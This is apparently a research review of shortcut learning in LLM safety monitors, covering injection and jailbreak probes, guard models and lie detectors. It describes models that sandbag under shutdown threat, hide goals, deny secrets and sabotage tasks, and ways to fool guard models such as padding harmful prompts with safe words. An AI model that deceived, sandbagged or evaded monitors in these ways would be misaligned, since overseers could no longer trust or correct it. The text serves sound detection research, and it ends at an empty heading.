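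The remaining repair, subspace projection, removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify which dataset an example came from. It lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall, with a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify datasets seem to carry some information about harm as well. This is plausible when a kind of attack appears in only one or two datasets, because signs of the dataset and signs of the attack then largely coincide.

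### Formats, keywords and answer lengths

A drop in accuracy on new data doesn't show what a classifier learned. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* by changing the content of prompts while keeping their form. They trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca or Dolly and harmful prompts from an attack collection. On prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the attacks while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful.

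When GPT-4o rephrased some of the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of the attack collections, along with certain trigger words. The first experiment supports this well, but the rephrasing experiment is weaker evidence. They didn't also rephrase the harmful prompts, and a probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would have given the same result. Their probes did tend to do that. Those trained on Alpaca and one of two attack sets correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, which they hadn't seen, but caught at most 31% of the attacks in HarmBench, and in one case none. The underlying models did much better when asked whether a prompt was safe. Three of them were right on at least 96% of each dataset tested. So the models could recognize the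 harm, but the probes didn't learn to detect it from the activations.

Guard models can develop a weakness similar to that of a linear probe, even though they have far more capacity. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) examined WildGuard, whose training data *GLiGuard* reused, and Nvidia's NemoGuard, built by Ghosh and colleagues. In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. The five tokens most strongly associated with the safe label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

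Tasawong and colleagues appended up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. The number of prompts accepted rose from about 40 to 135 for NemoGuard and from about 5 to 20 for WildGuard. They also gave both models meaningless strings of harmful-associated words. The models generally flagged these strings more often than strings of random words, and more often as the strings got longer.

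Keywords may also help explain why WildGuard does better on some benchmarks than others. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, was 98% on XSTest, where harmless prompts have roughly the same mix of keywords as its training data. It was 40% on OR-Bench, where harmless prompts contain twice as many harmful-associated words as safe-associated ones. The comparison is loose because OR-Bench was built to provoke mistaken refusals and precision also depends on how many of the prompts are harmful. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, even though they contain far more safe-associated than harmful-associated words, so keywords influence its decisions but clearly don't determine them.

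To reduce that influence, Tasawong and colleagues had WildGuard score each prompt a second time with the words shuffled, and subtracted part of the second score from the first. At the strongest setting for harmful-associated words, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3% because the keywords had also been responsible for some correct flags.

A single dataset can also contain both sources. MedHallu, a benchmark of medical hallucinations, pairs a reference conclusion from another dataset with a false answer written by a language model. Its labels therefore separate one kind of writer from another as well as true from false. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 benchmarks, several of them about truthfulness, with a classifier whose only inputs were six surface features of the answer: the number of negations, whether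 the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the length in words, the average word length and the share of distinct words.

These six features gave an AUROC of 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.973 on HaluEval QA. In HaluEval QA, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so a lie detector trained on it could do very well by measuring length. Testing the detector on the HaluBench benchmark would mostly repeat this problem, because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA with their labels unchanged.

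On TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.715, and most of the signal came from negation. This signal is partly legitimate, because "no" is often the right answer to a question based on a misconception. To test whether it does any damage, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that most reinforced the surface pattern, which left 476 of 790. They trained nine classifiers on the full and the reduced set, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features typical of true answers.

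Five of the nine did significantly better after training on the reduced set. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B went from 27% to 45% correct, still worse than guessing. On 131 pairs written without that trick, the change made no significant difference for any of the nine. The surface features mainly did harm on examples written to expose them, but a user trying to fool a lie detector could write such examples too.

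### Football tweets and prolific authors

Researchers who study abusive language described the same problem several years earlier. Abuse is rare on social media, at most about 3% of tweets by one estimate, so dataset creators often searched for topics that attract it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined how this affected six datasets. The most popular, a collection of about 16,000 tweets by Waseem and Hovy, contained many posts about whether women should be football commentators. The words most strongly associated with abuse in that dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a sample of tweets that was closer to random, at least nine of the top ten were swear words, slurs or insults.

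Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. The classifier had learned to associate these topics with abuse because of the search terms used to collect the training tweets. A difference between websites can't explain the result, since all the text came from Twitter.

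The classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 80.5 on held-out tweets from the same collection but only 53 to 62 on the other five datasets. Classifiers trained on the two largest datasets, which were closer to random samples, lost about three points when tested on each other's data. Those two datasets also contain more explicit abuse, which is easier to recognize, so the sampling may not explain all the difference.

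In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) tried to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of platform by sampling the same text both at random and by topic. Choosing posts by topic instead of at random lowered the F1 for abusive posts from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia discussions and from 33.7 to 28.9 on comments from another platform. The difference between the platforms was larger than either effect of sampling. The scores reflect how hard each sample was to classify and don't test whether classifiers treat topic words, such as football terms, as signs of abuse. But they suggest that combining platforms can matter more than choosing posts by topic.

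The Waseem and Hovy tweets had a second flaw, which would have remained even if annotators had labeled every tweet correctly. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. They calculate that a rule that only recognized those two users would get an F1 of 87%. Two published methods had reported scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. In both, test tweets had influenced training, and correcting that lowered their F1, averaged over the classes, to 73% and 80%. When Arango and colleagues also put each author's tweets in either the training or the test data, but not both, and classified tweets only as hateful or not, the scores were 44% and 35%.

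Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the training data by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from a second dataset. On a third dataset, the two methods' F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% and 62%, but F1 averaged over both classes rose by only four and seven points. The share of harmless tweets that the methods wrongly flagged rose from 4% and 7% to 58% and 68%. This may be because Arango and colleagues took only hateful tweets from the second dataset, so the methods learned to treat anything typical of that dataset as a sign of hate.

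Adding whole datasets seems to work better. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, found that training on a combination of hate-speech datasets made models more robust, even with the total amount of data held constant. But Fomin's probes were trained on 16 datasets at a time and still did much worse on a dataset left out of training.

### New kinds of attack

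A dataset left out of training may contain a kind of attack that appears in none of the others. A classifier that misses this attack has failed to generalize, but not necessarily because it relied on a shortcut. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector was 100% accurate on a random split and 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to three types withheld from training. The new attack types may not explain the whole drop, because 70% of the test prompts in the random split shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

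The same ambiguity affects coefficient retention. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcut features on Llama. It contains nearly all of the password-extraction attacks, and every Mosscap prompt begins with the same instructions about guarding the same password. Without Mosscap, a feature would lose weight whether it correctly detects those attacks or only recognizes the instructions. When Fomin removed all 14 features, average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

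Datasets may also disagree about what counts as an attack. One of the 18 datasets includes political bias among its attack types, but another might label the same prompts harmless. A classifier could score lower because of this disagreement, even if it didn't miss a new attack or use a shortcut.

Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. If unfamiliar attacks were the main problem, this should have lowered accuracy much more than leaving out one dataset. It did for plainly harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in outside material, it fell by a point or less. Either the classifier had learned little about the attack from the other datasets in those categories, or their attacks were so different that each left-out dataset was already new. Both are possible, since InjecAgent hides its instructions in the output of software tools,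 and BIPIA hides them in emails, code and tables.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. New attacks can't explain errors on the harmless datasets, because those datasets contain no attacks. Leaving out Dolly or OpenOrca, two similar collections of ordinary instructions, had little effect, with false-positive rates of 0.4% for Dolly and 2% for OpenOrca. This is probably because the training data still included the other collection, whereas without Enron most of the remaining emails were attacks.

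## Lies labeled by the prompt that produced them

A lie detector is a safety classifier meant to detect when a model is being dishonest. Models seldom lie unprompted in ways that anyone can confirm, so researchers usually get examples by telling a model to lie or putting it under pressure. Having the same model answer the same questions honestly and dishonestly avoids mismatched datasets, but the two sets of answers still follow different prompts. If the prompt determines the label, a detector can score well by recognizing the instruction to lie, the role the model is playing or a change of context.

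### False statements, lies and strategic lies

A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia has made a false statement. Most lie-detection research calls it a lie if the model believes the capital is Canberra. The lie is strategic if the model is trying to make someone believe it for some further purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that detectors are most needed for strategic lies, because a model that lies strategically might also try to get around ordinary tests.

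It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a lie was strategic. Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from animal research. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. A model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

A harder case is a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor or just picked up a habit, and the summaries would look the same either way. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the situation and see how the model's behavior changes.

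A model's beliefs are also hard to establish. A model playing a dishonest spokesperson might be lying, or it might just be following an instruction to write fiction. It might even treat the spokesperson's claims as true while in the role. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts appeared to change what a model believed, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one could still be honest.

### Labels from instructions, contradictions and judges

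The simplest way to label an answer as honest or a lie is by the instruction that produced it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a test set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, using 64 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. They caution that some of the prompts, such as role-play prompts, may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief.

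Other researchers ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and label the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. If a model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question sounds malicious, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie told to avoid helping.

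This method relies on the answer key. If the key is wrong, the method labels a model a liar for switching from the key's answer to the right one. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for these examples, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model can also make mistakes, but manual spot checks suggested that about a third of the source questions may have faulty keys. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much this affects results that use the benchmark.

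Researchers can also have a judge model assign the labels, sometimes giving it information that the detector won't get. Many datasets combine these methods, for example by using a judge to check the contradictions.

### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

For some of the best-known deception probes, the instruction is the only source of the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained theirs. One version of each example begins with "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks for a deceptive person instead. The researchers insert the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's reply in both versions, so none of the training examples contains a lie that the model chose to tell. The probe learns to tell from the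 activations which prompt preceded the statement. The researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

Researchers hope that the instruction puts the model into a dishonest state that also occurs when it lies for its own reasons. Early results gave this some support. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). These situations have little in common with statements about whales, so a probe that had learned only the wording of its training prompts should have failed.

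But the probe also flagged honest text. Natarajan and colleagues describe false alarms on fiction and role-play, and cite a 2024 analysis by Levy which found that related classifiers mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. On Liars' Bench, probes of this kind performed close to chance in many settings. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the probe's threshold using individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected this, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

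Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to find out what determines how well they work. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer of the model and the tokens the probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of statements only 2.5%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of particular statements.

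Those percentages would be much the same if the probes had learned to recognize the instruction. The honest and dishonest training examples contain the same facts and differ only in their instructions, so changing the instructions changes what separates them, while changing the facts does not. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while the inserted replies were always statements of fact.

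A test that matched probes to types of deception provides better evidence for intent. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, and generated test replies for each. The matching probe was among the best three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. So the probes seem to respond to something more specific than an instruction to misbehave. However, the researchers also produced the test replies by telling the model to deceive or not to, in different words, so a probe that had learned the gist of an instruction could do well on them.

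Targeted instructions helped less on existing datasets. Across ten of these, the original instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement had 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, which is an upper bound rather than an estimate of performance on new data. With Gemma, the original pair scored only 0.518 on sandbagging, so the earlier success on sandbagging may depend on the model.

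Cooney and colleagues also tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions on 31 models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies that a detector correctly passes. The median was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original pair. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on its predecessor.

In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a system prompt tells the model to act as an aircraft maker's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The model still answers a safety question truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about "overt lies" correctly does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, while the "overt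 lie" probe may respond more to whether the facts are right. If so, at least one of their best probes partly detects content, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that such probes capture intent.

### True and false answers after the same prompt

If a probe relies on the prompt, it should fail when true and false answers follow the same prompt. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made this their main test of eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They wrote prompts for 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with about 100 questions for each. Three models answered every question twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, leaving 8,916 answers after filtering.

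At first, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built a test in which being correct means breaking an instruction. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B:

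| Probe's training data | What differs between honest and dishonest examples | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill instruction pairs | System prompt | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" follow-ups | System prompt and answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | Answer | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | Statement | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
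| New probe | Statement or answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe and the "Did you lie?" probe were both trained on honest and dishonest examples with different system prompts, and their performance fell below chance when the prompts were the same. The performance of a probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts, hardly changed. But that probe failed almost completely when the correct answer broke an instruction. In DolusChat, truthful replies repeat information from the system prompt and dishonest ones contradict it, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt rather than honesty.

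To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added examples with system prompts that tell the model to answer incorrectly, and paired each with both a true and a false answer. They designed these examples with the instruction-breaking test in mind, so the perfect score on that test is unsurprising. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training data covered only simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and included no flat-earthers or medieval physicians.

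Labeling by instruction doesn't always cause a failure this severe. An older probe used nearly the same prompts and facts but a different method of finding the direction in the activations, and it still scored 0.824 with the shared prompt. Some shortcuts probably remain unidentified. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the instruction-breaking test and two others designed to expose shortcuts, but it scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

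Whether 0.438 counts as a failure depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character. In the shared-prompt test, they inserted correct answers where the model would normally have said the opposite. A probe that measured whether the model was set to deceive might reasonably give both the correct and the false answers high scores, but a user couldn't use those scores to identify the false ones.

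### Detectors trained on varied writing styles

A probe trained on a narrow set of prompts can pick up their writing style as well as the instruction to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the writing style changed. Papernotes (2026), a site that summarizes research papers, lists eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and mock Shakespeare, and gives a mean AUROC of 0.485 across them for the largest model. After training on four of the styles, the probe for that model scored 0.983 on the other four. The paper attributes the fragility to narrow training data, not to a limit of probes themselves.

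That is good evidence that varied data can remove a dependence on style, but weaker evidence that the repaired probes detect lies. According to Papernotes, 29% to 41% of the examples labeled "deceptive" may not be real deception, because the model sometimes answered correctly even when the prompt told it to lie. A perfect detector of false answers couldn't distinguish those examples from honest ones. If they made up 29% of the "deceptive" examples, its AUROC would be about 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5, or 0.86, and at 41% it would be 0.80. If the estimate is right, a probe that scores 0.998 must be detecting the instruction, or some state that the instruction causes, whether or not the model then lies.

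*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the activation directions a deception probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training source. Having a language model pick more promising directions by reading examples of text that activated them closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging.

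### Fine-tuned detectors and unfamiliar lies

A detector trained on many kinds of lie might have to learn what they have in common. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project for Anthropic's fellows program. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models. They designed 12 settings to produce on-policy lies, because training on off-policy lies might explain why earlier detectors had failed.

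In one setting, the system prompt tells a chess-playing model that it will be shut down and deleted if its rating rises too high. The model then chooses a bad move and stands by it. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. The model picks a starred wrong answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Other settings use public-relations roles or test for sycophancy, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. A variant, self-sycophancy, tests whether a model judges text differently when the text is presented as its own.

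Hopkins and colleagues first looked for answers under pressure that conflicted with answers to a neutral question. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with full information about the correct answers. The review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% of the self-sycophancy labels were unstable.

Some of the changes happen by chance. When a model is uncertain about a question, adding a hint may change its answer, sometimes toward the user's opinion and sometimes away from it. The original method counted every change toward the user's opinion as sycophancy, so its false-positive rate was probably highest on questions where the model was uncertain. A detector trained on those labels could learn to flag uncertainty.

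GPT-5 was instructed not to infer intent and to call a statement a lie if it conflicted with the evidence in the transcript or with the known answer. The final labels therefore mostly identify contradictions and false statements, not strategic lies. But the instructions also define omission as deliberately leaving out important information, which is hard to judge without considering intent.

As a check, one of the researchers labeled ten examples in each of six categories and five in a seventh. GPT-5 agreed with 53 of these 65 labels (82%), and agreement ranged from 6 of 10 for games to 10 of 10 for sycophancy. These samples are small enough that agreement on 8 of 10, as for factual lies, is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The published comparison with the human labels omits self-sycophancy, where the labels were so unstable.

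Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half the lie categories and tested on the other half. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the categories included in training. On the other categories, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than a prompted model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help with unfamiliar lies.

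Detectors transferred better between lies that were similar on the surface. One trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't do a task with ASCII characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, which involves a similar claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never flagged sandbagging.

### Three explanations for the failure

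Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers. If it can't tell that the star influenced it, its account of its reasoning is false but it isn't hiding anything, so there may be no internal sign of a lie for the detector to find. The label would still be correct by GPT-5's rule. Models did better when asked to assess a transcript in the third person than when asked "Did you lie?", which supports this explanation. But in the simplest versions of these prompts, only the third-person one let the model write out its reasons before answering, which could account for part of the difference. Lack of access also can't explain how the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types. They must have used other clues for such cases, perhaps the star, which is visible in the transcript.

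Another explanation is that some of the lies are reflexes. A model with low confidence may switch its answer because of how a question is framed, without aiming to mislead the user. The unstable self-sycophancy labels are consistent with this, but they don't show why the model changed its answer. Reflexes make the labels wrong only if the goal is to detect strategic lies. A reflexive falsehood is still a valid positive example for detecting false statements, and a detector that had learned to recognize them should have worked on other types of lies too.

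The third explanation is that the labels are wrong. If a role changes what the model believes, an answer that contradicts its earlier one isn't a lie, and a detector trained on such examples learns to spot a change of context. This would explain why training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. But von Klinski and colleagues' best probe could tell true answers from false ones even after a flat-earther's prompt, so the model must keep some information about what it would otherwise say. A role is therefore less likely to replace the model's beliefs completely, although the model could keep that information without believing it.

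Bad labels are also unlikely to be the only explanation, because Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt, which would have been impossible if the labels were mostly noise. But Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 could share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

Perfect labels wouldn't prevent the failure, because a detector can still learn a separate shortcut for each setting, such as the star in one and the threat of deletion in another. Training one detector on the original labels and another on GPT-5's labels would show how much the label errors matter, but Hopkins and colleagues compare only how often the models lied according to each set of labels.

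### Lies that no prompt asked for

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning (2026)* compares lies that followed an added instruction with spontaneous lies. The detector gave the deceptive reply a higher score than the truthful one for 90% to 100% of the instructed lies. For spontaneous lies, the figures with on-policy detectors were 61% for an 8B model and 72% for a 70B model. With off-policy detectors, they were 54% and 53%. At the threshold the researchers used, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model.

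The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. But a selection effect may explain why it missed them. If instructions tend to produce blatant lies, training data collected that way will include few subtle ones.

Instead of using an instruction, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to keep a secret. One of their models acts on the belief that the user is a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, it uses feminine forms, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it says it has no information. Its written reasoning mentions the secret, which the researchers took as evidence that the denial was a lie.

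On models like this, Goldowsky-Dill-style probes had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, almost the same as guessing, compared with 0.85 on instructed lies. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that didn't suit the new data. The probes also did poorly when a system prompt gave the model the secret about gender, with an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning can't explain the whole drop. This style of lie itself seems hard for them to detect.

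A judge model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that selection favored it. They had discarded any transcript in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, so a reader of the reasoning had a good chance of catching each lie left in the test.

### Labels that the transcript can confirm

The most favorable results for probes come from a dataset with a different kind of label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes are false, whatever its intent. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts. In those labeled as lies, the final reply contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so a reader can check the label without knowing anything about the model's inner state.

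For about three-quarters of the transcripts, the team took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label applies to the reply to that question:

| Earlier answer | Reply to the added question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Lie |
| Deceptive | Yes | Lie |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

A prompt that leads to a deceptive first answer appears with both labels, as do the replies "yes" and "no". The probe can't predict the label from any of these alone, so it has to relate the reply to the earlier answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and the number of messages. In the groups with on-policy text, they added off-policy examples so that the probe couldn't use the difference between the two to predict the label. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong,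 though this measures disagreement with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, not with people, under a similar definition.

The team tested the probes on AI agents doing coding and system administration, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On the SHADE-Arena and BashArena benchmarks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. The team chose these thresholds using the test data, so false-positive rates could differ in deployment.

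In these tests too, a prompt told the agent to misbehave, but the labels also depended on what the agent did. A judge model marked the step where the agent began the side task, and earlier steps counted as harmless even though the secret instruction was already in place. A probe that had only learned to recognize the instruction would have wrongly flagged those earlier steps. However, the AUROC combines those steps with steps from agents that had no side task, so it doesn't show how well the probe did on the harder task of telling apart steps before and after the side task began.

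Results were more mixed for models with hidden goals. Most of these models came from Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of eight models and tested whether it could tell false denials of a real goal from true denials of goals the model didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at math. These figures describe relatively clear cases, because the test included only lies that a monitor had caught by reading the model's reasoning and only honest denials that the monitor had cleared. A simpler method did about as well by comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied. Its median AUROC was 0.913, and the probes' was 0.908.

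The probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena up to the full training set of about 153,000 examples, whereas Hopkins and colleagues' detectors improved little after the first 400. The two teams used different models, detectors and tests, so the contrast doesn't prove that better labels caused it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the system prompt mentioned a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of honest ones. When the prompt mentioned a free user, the probe flagged 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may believe it has no hidden goal when the prompt mentions a free user. If so, those denials are honest, and labeling them as lies because of the model's training would be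 a mistake.

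## Harmful requests chosen because a model refused them

A model's own refusals can also determine which examples enter a training set. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) proposes Latent Guard, an activation probe that scores a user's request before the model replies. It is meant to catch harmful requests that the model would comply with, such as jailbreaks, but its training data consist of harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered. A probe that only predicted refusals would fit these data perfectly and still miss the requests Latent Guard is meant to catch.

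### Latent Guard's training recipe

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, reproduced the recipe on 15 models. For each model, they took 100 harmful requests it refused from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and 100 harmless requests it answered from Alpaca and the safe half of XSTest. Latent Guard averages each group's activations at each layer. To score a new request, it takes the cosine similarity between the request's activations and the harmful average at each layer, subtracts the cosine similarity to the harmless average, and averages the differences over all layers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or more.

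The recipe fills only two of the four possible cells:

| | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 100 |

In the selection formula, let x be whether the model refuses. The filter drops every harmless request that the model refused, so the ratio for refused requests is infinite. It also drops every harmful request that the model answered, so the ratio for answered requests is zero. No amount of such data can show whether the probe has learned "harmful" or "will be refused". The two groups also come from different datasets, so the probe could instead learn to recognize which dataset a request came from.

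Other researchers have used almost the same contrast and called it refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains a "refusal prober" on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones to find the features involved in refusing. It leaves out harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, because the model is already misbehaving in those cases.

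### Evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately

Zhao and colleagues had a reason to think their probe would learn harm anyway. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its own turn. For the two kinds of request missing from the table, they examined the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply. Harmful requests that the model answered had activations closer to those of other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to those of other answered requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. Latent Guard therefore uses the activations at the end of the request.

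In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers raise the objection that the activations just before the reply might still represent harm, if the model refuses some harmless requests because it mistakes them for harmful ones. To rule this out, they added a question to each request, such as whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harm direction (the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the request) changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

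The result shows that the two directions do different things, but the unchanged "No" is ambiguous. According to Zhao and colleagues' slides, the refusal direction also produces "No" when the request is to make a bomb. The direction may make words like "No" more likely whatever the model's judgment. One of the researchers accepts a similar explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post, writing that the direction may work by directly eliciting refusal tokens.

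A problem with the labels affects the clustering evidence. For the analysis at the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues determined which requests the model "accepted" by running it without the fixed tokens that follow the request, which makes it refuse less. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that it mostly made the replies incoherent. For Llama-3-8B, the group of "accepted" harmful requests grew from 39 to 226, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%. The model had therefore not agreed to most of these requests, so it would not be surprising if they resembled refused ones.

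Evidence from other models still suggests that the harm and refusal directions are partly separate. *HARC* (2026) reports that they diverge in certain layers in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them in the reasoning model GPT-OSS. These findings don't establish which direction a probe follows when its training data confound harm with refusal.

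### Comparing models that disagree

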